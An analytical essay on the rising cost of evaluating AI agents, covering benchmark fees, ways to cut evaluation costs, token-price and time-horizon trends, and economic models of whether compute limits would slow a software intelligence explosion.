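The table gives the API fees for running one agent once on each of seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The medians come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), and most of the ranges come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April review by the EvalEval Coalition.

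| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | n/a | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |
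| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |

Token prices explain much of the spread. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 but only $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a million output tokens cost $75 with Opus but $0.40 with Flash. The $1,600 run used Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, and the $2,829 run used OpenAI's o3. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

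Newer prices come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs each model with the same agent software. *EarlyEval* lists the cost of one pass for three models, retrieved in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | "Claude 5" | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| Commit0 (building libraries) | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
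| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| All five | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

The "Claude 5" label doesn't identify an exact model. Hugging Face's copy of the index from 2 June lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the newest Claude model. On SWE-bench Verified, these three models cost $1.43 to $1.87 per task, compared with a median of $3.26 on the benchmark's Mini version in the older data. The agent software and tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't reliably measure the change in prices.

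Benchmarks that test agents on research cost more per task. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. With o1, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the rollouts cost about $400 per paper in API fees, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with the smaller o3-mini added $1,320, and GPU rental brought one full evaluation to about $9,500. Using o1 as the judge would have raised the grading cost to about $16,600, about twice the cost of the rollouts. A version that checks the code without running it costs about $4,200.

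*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) kept costs lower by limiting each attempt to one GPU. Each of its five tasks costs $10 to $20 in API fees and takes 12 to 24 hours. An agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 attempts, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours, so a shorter time limit might have saved money without changing the result much.

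Some of this evaluation spending pays for training models rather than running a language model, so it shouldn't count towards inference's share of compute. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 GPU-hours for each of 75 data science competitions, and one pass with o1-preview costs about $5,500. Roughly half of that pays for GPUs on which the agent trains its own small models. The Well, a set of physics simulations, needs no language model. Testing one new design on it takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, which cost about $2,400 in total at April 2026 rental prices.

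### What multiplies the bill

Most published totals cover a single attempt per task. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000 for one agent. Repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. The Hugging Face review cites an agent that solved 60% of TAU-bench tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs.

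Evaluations of reasoning models need to be repeated even when the models don't use tools. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's book on post-training, the Olmo 3 team found that scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a small coding benchmark, became stable only when the team ran it ten times per model.

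Each extra model or agent program adds a full set of runs. Kapoor and colleagues tested at most two programs per benchmark. The choice of program can change the cost considerably. A separate $22,000 study described in the review found that costs differed 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks. Extra reasoning effort lengthens each attempt and raises the cost of every run.

Developers also pay again for each version they test. The medians in the first table add up to $790 for running one agent once on all seven benchmarks, so a team that tested 30 versions three times each would spend about $71,000.

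Evaluating multiple checkpoints during training multiplies the cost in the same way. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) reports 720 H100-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 to evaluate it on two coding benchmarks, with 16 or 32 answers per question. Evaluating 24 checkpoints this thoroughly would take as much machine time as the training run. Pythia, a family of small open models, includes 2,464 public checkpoints, and researchers calculated that evaluating them could cost more than pretraining.

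### Paying more without scoring higher

On Online Mind2Web, the agent program Browser-Use scored 40% with Claude Sonnet 4 and cost $1,577, while another, SeeAct, scored 42% with GPT-5 and cost $171. Browser-Use cost about nine times as much with no detectable improvement in score. The two-point gap doesn't show that SeeAct was better, because chance could easily produce it with 300 tasks and one run each. On GAIA, the agent with o3 scored 28.5% and cost $2,828, while another agent scored 57.6% and cost $1,686.

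Across the leaderboard, the most expensive run offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. These were mostly single runs, so some of the losses may be noise, but the extra reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy.

Accuracy rose with the number of tokens on six of the nine benchmarks, so more compute isn't generally useless. Some of the apparent waste also came from prices. Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient choices on three of eight benchmarks when judged by tokens, but on only one when judged by cost.

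Kapoor and colleagues had to throw away some results they had paid for because they discovered after the runs that one agent program for TAU-bench included actual test questions among its examples.

### Running fewer tasks

Evaluators can make ordinary question sets much smaller. Running HELM, a 2022 suite from Stanford, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000. A later analysis found that evaluators could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less compute. A separate method used 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU to estimate scores on the full test, with an error of about 2%.

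Agent benchmarks can't be shortened nearly as much, partly because they have so few tasks to begin with. A benchmark of 50 tasks, for example, can't be cut by a factor of 100. Results also depend on both the agent program and the model, so a subset of tasks that works for existing agents may work less well for a new one.

Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because these give the most information about an agent's ability. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of agents that solve the task. This product is 0.25 for a task half the agents solve and about 0.05 for one that 95% solve. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, which makes an evaluation 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if tasks cost the same (rounded to 2 to 3.5 times in the review). Agent rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with rankings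 on the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. The method needs five to ten full evaluations first, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty.

Two newer results exceed those factors. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) drew random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark and kept a rank correlation of 0.932 at 82% lower cost, a factor of about 5.6. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) reached 0.99 with 17% of the runs, a factor of about 5.9. Both combine results from several benchmarks or skills, so an unlucky choice in one can be offset by another. Ndzomga found that an unlucky random subset of a single benchmark could lower the correlation to 0.54. Agent evaluations can shrink more than the April review suggested, but far less than sets of short questions.

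### Stopping runs early

EarlyEval shortens each run instead of dropping tasks. After every step, two small classifiers trained on earlier agents' runs estimate whether the agent will succeed or fail. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system ends the run and records the prediction as the result. For example, an agent that keeps repeating the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. In one successful 45-step run, the agent made the correct fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

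With a strict threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the method cut steps by 26% and input tokens by 33%, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. A looser threshold cut steps by 63% but changed scores by 4.1 points. The recommended settings cut steps by 13% to 26% across three benchmarks, a reduction by a factor of at most 1.35. An evaluator could also use a smaller set of tasks, but the combined reduction would probably be less than the product of the two, because outcomes are hardest to predict on medium-difficulty tasks.

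### Why a correct ranking isn't enough

Scores on a leaderboard may range from 20% to 80%, so an error of two points leaves most agents in the right order. But an experimenter usually compares two versions of the same agent, whose scores may differ by only a point or two.

Suppose an agent always solves 200 of 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. Its average score is 60%, but the score from a single pass through the tasks has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The difference between two passes has a standard deviation of 2 points, so a change that truly adds 2 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging eight passes of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 points, and a team would then detect the improvement about 80% of the time. Those 16 passes would cost $12,160 at GPT-5.5's June 2026 cost of $760 per pass.

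Running only the 200 uncertain tasks would give the same precision for 40% of the cost, if the change affects only those tasks. But the team would miss any progress on the 100 unsolved tasks and any regressions on the 200 easy ones. Filters based on many agents' results also can't reliably identify the uncertain tasks, since this agent may always solve a task that only half of all agents solve.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested smaller evaluations on successive versions of a data analysis agent at Meta. The company had run its 519-question benchmark 574 times in 52 days, at about three hours per run. The best method chose each question based on the agent's earlier answers. Its estimate differed from the full score by an average of 1.03 points with 200 questions and 1.97 points with 100. Errors of this size are small enough to spot a serious fault but could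 hide a one-point gain. Meta adopted a fixed set of questions covering the range of difficulty, which was simpler but had a slightly larger error.

Estimates of absolute scores can be much worse across different agents. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model chose 20% of the tasks in each of ten benchmark settings before the agent had attempted any. The success rates estimated from those tasks were off by 0.06 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ndzomga likewise advises against using the reduced sets for claims about absolute ability.

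Early stopping can introduce errors that favour one version of an agent over another. When the system stops only runs that look like failures, it also cuts off some that would have recovered. On TerminalBench, this lowered scores by 2.0 points on average, but by 4.6 points for OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5. If a team's change helps its agent recover late in a task, early stopping could hide the benefit, and repeating the evaluation wouldn't correct the error.

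### List prices and the cost of compute

Outside evaluators usually pay the developer's list price, which can change even when the work stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. They also received API credits from OpenAI, which many independent groups don't have.

A laboratory that tests its own model pays for chips, power and staff, but not the profit margin. Companies don't publish this cost, so any estimate of it from list prices is a guess. If the cost were a fifth of the list price, OpenAI would pay about $620 instead of $3,095 to run GPT-5.5 once on the five OpenHands benchmarks. The cost to a company short of chips could be higher, because the same machines could have served customers or run another experiment.

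Running models on owned or rented GPUs can cost more per token than using a commercial API. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested 20 models 80 times each on 120 maths questions, which took 7,445 GPU-hours and 2.96 billion tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $14,900, or $5 per million tokens, which is over twelve times Gemini 2.0 Flash's list price for output.

### Evaluation's share of development

Few developers record evaluation separately, and none of the available records isolates agent evaluation at a frontier laboratory.

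| Project | Total measured | Evaluation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi, a speech model | Development, excluding its text model | 7.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Work on the post-training recipe | 10–20% |
| *The Bicameral Model* | All experiments for one paper | 2% |
| Code model with 1.5B or 7B parameters | One training run and one evaluation | 4–5% |

López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), who had access to logs of 3,534 training runs, report the figure for Moshi in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Routine checks on held-out data took another 2.8%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to producing samples for people to judge. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which links two language models running in parallel, used about 500 of its 26,000 GPU-hours for evaluation.

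*Olmo 3* reports the highest evaluation share, but only for post-training, which used 21% of the project's GPU-hours. If evaluation took 10% to 20% of post-training GPU-hours for every model, it would account for 2% to 4% of the whole project's, plus any used to evaluate models before post-training.

The share must be far higher for teams that build an agent around someone else's model, because they don't train anything and almost all their experimental compute goes to running the agent. She and Lin describe benchmark runs as a major part of their agent's workload but don't give a percentage.

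### Is evaluation "the new compute bottleneck"?

The title of the Hugging Face review fits outside evaluators better than large laboratories. A university group that can afford to fine-tune a small model may be unable to afford repeated tests of a frontier agent. Princeton University's team has already had to choose its priorities, and it has stopped adding new models while it works on reliability, according to its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site.

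The review says that evaluation still looks like a "rounding error" for frontier models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Even the $320,000 version of the leaderboard, which covers nine models, costs only 0.6% of $50 million. A tenth of $50 million would pay for testing 110 checkpoints eight times each on all five OpenHands benchmarks at the "Claude 5" list prices, which is a lot of testing but not an absurd amount for a large company. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that thorough evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so $5 million would have been 0.1% of that.

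Evaluation can still delay a laboratory that can easily afford it. Checkpoint selection, for example, took 12 hours and delayed the Olmo 3 team. A benchmark with 24-hour attempts, such as MLE-Bench, delays a decision by a day no matter how many machines the team has.

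## Trends in token prices, task length and cost per task

The price of a token, the cost of a given task and the cost of the longest task a new model can do have changed at very different rates, and not all in the same direction. A team can repeat last year's benchmark with a cheaper model, but finding the limits of the newest model requires longer tasks, which use more tokens.

### Token prices and the cost of a fixed task

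*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for the middle tier (1.6-fold). Six years at the faster rate would give only a 44-fold fall, so the 600-fold figure probably compares an expensive early model with a cheap recent one. Flagship model prices showed almost no steady decline, because reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

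Prices at the top have fallen since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.1 cost nearly twice as much in September 2025. But running Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed costs double, which is slightly more than the old Opus price.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, because buyers can switch to a smaller model once it matches an older, larger one. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, Cottier reports yearly falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the steepest falls came in the last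 year of that period, so they may not have continued.

The March 2026 revision of *The Price of Progress* gives a newer, lower estimate, with the price of a given benchmark score falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of obtaining a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. The rate depends on the test, and the 900-fold figure is a poor guide to what a typical experiment will save.

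The lower price per token could also overstate the fall in evaluation cost if the cheaper model needed more tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI checked this against the token counts from its own evaluations, in a note quoted by the blog Simian Words. The gap was largest for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold. Growing token use therefore offset only a small part of the saving. The evaluations mostly used short questions, though, and agents' token use can grow much faster.

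### How long the tasks have become

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve to success rate against human time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours.

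GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

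The length of the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate has grown faster in recent years than over the whole record. In January, METR (2026) calculated that it doubled every 196.5 days over the full period since 2019, and every 130.8 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year.

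The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older task suite had few tasks that long. The newer suite has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the older data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be biased too.

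The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Costs measured on short tasks may be of little use for predicting how costs grow on long ones.

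### Tokens per task

Ord estimates, in an essay discussed below, that tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. Horizons that double every 196.5 days would grow about 8,000-fold in the same time. If both are roughly right, models now use about twelve times as many tokens for each hour of human work as they did at the start of that period. But the 100,000-fold figure is a round number for the whole period since GPT-2, so we can't tell from it whether the ratio is still rising.

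Recent flagship models also differ widely in how many tokens they generate. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing that Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens over nine evaluations, almost four times the median for competing models. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, so the extra tokens may have improved its results, but it was expensive to test even though its token price was lower than its predecessors’. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that its price is already too high to be justified for many tasks.

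### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether longer horizons were partly the result of heavier spending. He calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. This hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple, but it rises if costs grow faster than horizons, making agents less competitive with people even as they take on longer work.

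Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model until its performance levels off, and often well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart showing the horizon each model reaches as the spending limit per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so each constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1.

Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Before that point, a 10% increase in spending raises the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. At the "saturation point", a 10% increase in spending raises the horizon by only 1%, a threshold Ord accepts is somewhat arbitrary.

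The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply towards each model's limit:

| Model | Task length | Cost per human hour | Implied cost of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long appears to cost about 25 times as much. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and saturation. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

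He also lists reasons for doubt. The chart covers few models, and he compared costs with horizons instead of release dates. Some curves turn up at the end because the models gave their answers only at the last moment. Most importantly, METR had estimated the prices of the two models that most suggest an upward trend, o3 and GPT-5, from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

### Costs from individual runs

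A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's prices, then divided that by the cost of having a person do the same task. For each model, it included only successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. The median run cost about 3% as much as human labor, and this ratio didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

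The two methods differ mainly in what they divide by the horizon. Ord's method divides the maximum budget for any task by the horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a two-hour task and $30 on an eight-hour task. With a $10 limit per task, it fails every eight-hour task, and its fitted horizon is 1.5 hours. With a $40 limit, it completes some of them, which raises the fitted horizon to two hours. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, although the agent did two-hour tasks for $1 an hour and eight-hour tasks for $3.75 an hour.

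Similarly, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Raising the limit beyond $10 extended its horizon mostly through successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across the models, dividing the budget by the horizon gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of the runs, and an error that varies this much between models could hide or create a trend.

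This objection seems right to me about average costs. Ord's figures are still useful for setting a spending limit, because an agent needs the larger budget to reach its full reported horizon, even though most runs stop long before they use it up.

The reply also tested whether progress depends on expensive runs. It defined an affordable horizon as the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%.

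An agent that completes 60% of four-hour tasks and stays within the limit on 90% of those successes passes this test at four hours, because it completes 54% of the tasks within the limit. For models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The tighter caps excluded some models, but enough cheap ones remained to sustain that rate.

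The 3% figure has its own selection effects, because agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The median for successful runs therefore leaves out a large group of tasks. The same selection could also explain why longer successful tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones. When the reply included failures, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but stayed much the same for most other models.

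Failures matter more to an experimenter than to someone deciding whether finished work was worth the price. If a person costs $120 an hour, a successful attempt at a one-hour task that costs 3% as much comes to $3.60. If half the attempts fail and each failure costs three times as much as a success, the total spent per success is $14.40, or 12% of the human cost.

The token costs are also estimates. The records didn't separate input tokens from output tokens, so the reply averaged the two prices. Long agent runs use mostly input tokens, which are cheaper, so the average probably overstates their cost. If the overstatement grows with task length, correcting it would make the trend in cost ratios flatter or even downward. The agent software also varied between models. Errors in the human times affect the ratio too. An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction could move a ratio of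 3% to anywhere from 1.3% to 7%.

On balance, the run-level data are better evidence than points read from a chart, and they give little support to the claim that hourly costs are rising. They don't establish how hourly costs change on week-long tasks, which are longer than the horizons the data cover.

### A constant ratio still means a larger bill

If an agent costs 3% as much as a person at every task length, a task ten times as long costs ten times as much per attempt. The table assumes human labor costs $120 an hour. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, so the last column shows roughly what one evaluation would cost if every task had the stated length.

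| Human time | Human cost | One attempt at 3% | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | $3,600 |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | $36 | $36,000 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $144 | $144,000 |

A company that needs a week of engineering work would rather pay an agent's cost of $144 than a person's cost of $4,800, but a researcher measuring a success rate gets only one pass or fail from that attempt, the same as from a $3.60 attempt at a shorter task. Ord and the reply differ on whether agents are affordable compared with people, but even the more optimistic position implies that the absolute cost of an attempt at the frontier is rising. If the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays constant and task length doubles every 3.6 months, that cost rises about tenfold a year.

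### The break-even condition

The cost of one attempt is the average price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls by a factor of f and token use grows by a factor of k, then

new cost ÷ old cost = k ÷ f.

If the price per token falls by a factor of f and the number of tokens per attempt grows by a factor of k, an attempt becomes cheaper only if f is greater than k. If the number of attempts also grows, the whole experiment becomes cheaper only if f is greater than k multiplied by that growth factor.

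Suppose last year's best model cost an average of $5 per million tokens and used a million tokens on a one-hour task. This year's best model costs half as much per token and can do a ten-hour task, while a new small model matches last year's best at a tenth of its price.

| Task and model | Tokens | Price per million | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task, last year's best model | 1 million | $5.00 | $5.00 |
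| One-hour task, this year's small model | 1 million | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Ten-hour task, this year's best model | 10 million | $2.50 | $25.00 |

The price of a frontier token has halved, and the old task now costs a tenth as much as it did. But an attempt at the longest task costs five times as much as it did last year. It would cost the same as last year if it used 2 million tokens.

How quickly token use grows with task length makes a large difference. If tokens grow as the power a of task length, and tasks become h times as long, the break-even condition is

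f = h^a.

To keep cost per task constant when tasks become ten times as long, token prices must fall tenfold if token use grows in proportion to task length (a = 1), or a hundredfold if it grows with the square of length (a = 2). Token use can grow nearly with the square when agents resend their history at every turn. If prices fell only 1.9-fold a year, as in Du's cheapest tier, a task ten times as long could use at most 1.9 times as many tokens a year later without costing more.

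Epoch AI's price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year apply only to performance that an earlier model had already reached, where they would seem to meet this condition easily. No earlier model could do the longest new tasks, so buyers have not yet benefited from such a decline on those tasks.

In its response to Ord's work on inference costs, Epoch AI argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. Teams that can wait benefit from this, but their costs still grow. Suppose the longest task takes a human 40 hours this year, up from four last year, and the cost of a fixed task falls tenfold a year. If an attempt at each year's longest task costs 3% of the human cost, the four-hour task cost $14.40 last year and costs $1.44 now, while the 40-hour task costs $144. A team that stays a year behind pays $1.44 per attempt this year, a hundredth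 of the frontier cost, but next year it will move on to the 40-hour task and pay $14.40, ten times as much.

Cottier points out that a capability becomes widely accessible soon after it first appears, so evaluators who want to warn of it need to pay for the expensive tests before then rather than wait for the price to fall.

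## Economic models of costlier experiments

When each attempt at the longest tasks costs more, a laboratory can test fewer ideas with the same budget. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because AI systems may soon supply far more research labor while the stock of chips grows much more slowly. Researchers have used several economic models to study whether software improvements could then keep accelerating AI progress with no extra hardware, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends partly on how well extra labor can substitute for experiments.

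### How far labor can replace compute

These models usually combine labor L and research compute K into a single quantity, research effort:

effort = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here α is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory uses about σ% more compute per researcher. Enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the amount of compute caps effort no matter how much labor is added.

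Tom Davidson calculates these ceilings in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), giving the two inputs equal weight. An elasticity of 0.71, close to an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing, would limit software progress to about 6 times its present speed, while an elasticity of 0.83 would limit it to 32 times. Elasticity estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

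Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant labor could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. He puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and expects values in that range to make little difference until labor has grown enormously. By his formula, though, a thousandfold increase in labor makes progress 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and only 10 times as fast at 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms improve 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

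### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, headcount, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses raw compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that research compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute.

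Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute of the frontier model.

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs, so if a run at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor would be useless without more experiments. The two models' results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. In both cases companies shifted their spending towards compute, which looks as if they were substituting compute for labor if its price fell, but as if they depended on compute if its price rose.

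Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second model estimates the effect of an input that never varies in the data. The true ratio has probably changed. At the Allen Institute, for instance, development rose from about half of project compute to 82%.

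The first result is fragile too. With a different method of pricing compute, the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, if only by about one standard error. They do make one good argument against the raw-compute model. If that model were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the elasticity, but the elasticity changes completely.

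### Counting experiments instead of chips

The number of experiments a laboratory can run is its total compute divided by the compute each experiment uses. If total compute triples while the compute per experiment quadruples, the laboratory can run three-quarters as many experiments as before. The table applies the formula for research effort, with equal weights, to a laboratory whose labor grows tenfold and whose compute triples.

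| Elasticity | Research effort, cost per experiment unchanged | Research effort, cost per experiment quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.1× | 4.4× |
| 1 | 5.5× | 2.7× |
| 0.71 | 5.1× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 3.0× | 0.75× |

With a low elasticity, costlier experiments can cancel most of the benefit of automated labor. At any elasticity below 1, doubling the cost per experiment also halves the maximum rate of progress that unlimited labor could achieve.

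Published models treat this cost in incompatible ways. Forethought assumes that algorithms twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Such algorithms also allow twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so both inputs double, and effort doubles regardless of the elasticity. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, algorithmic gains don't change the number of experiments, because the frontier run that sets the size of an experiment benefits equally.

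Rollouts probably fall between these extremes, since a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency makes tokens only about 3.2 times cheaper under the square-root rule. The difference can decide whether progress accelerates. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and suppose that experiments become cheaper with the power s of software efficiency. If labor and experiments are complements and s is at most 1, progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if

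r × s > 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that r for language models is about 1.9 when research input is measured by the number of published papers. That passes the test if s is 1 and narrowly fails if s is 0.5, the value implied by the square-root rule. No value of r passes if longer tasks raise the cost of an experiment faster than better software lowers it, because s is then negative. Their other measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and compute, gives an r of about 0.96. They also calculate that the effective return on labor alone is a third of r if compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and the elasticity is 1. All their estimates then fall below the threshold.

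*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates progress with a range of plausible inputs and finds an intelligence explosion in 49% of draws. But the model uses compute only to run AI researchers and explicitly leaves out limits on experiments. Adding such a limit could lower the 49% but not raise it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include compute for experiments as an input, but they don't model a separate cost per experiment. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the increase at 9% for recent models, based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which they consider an overestimate.

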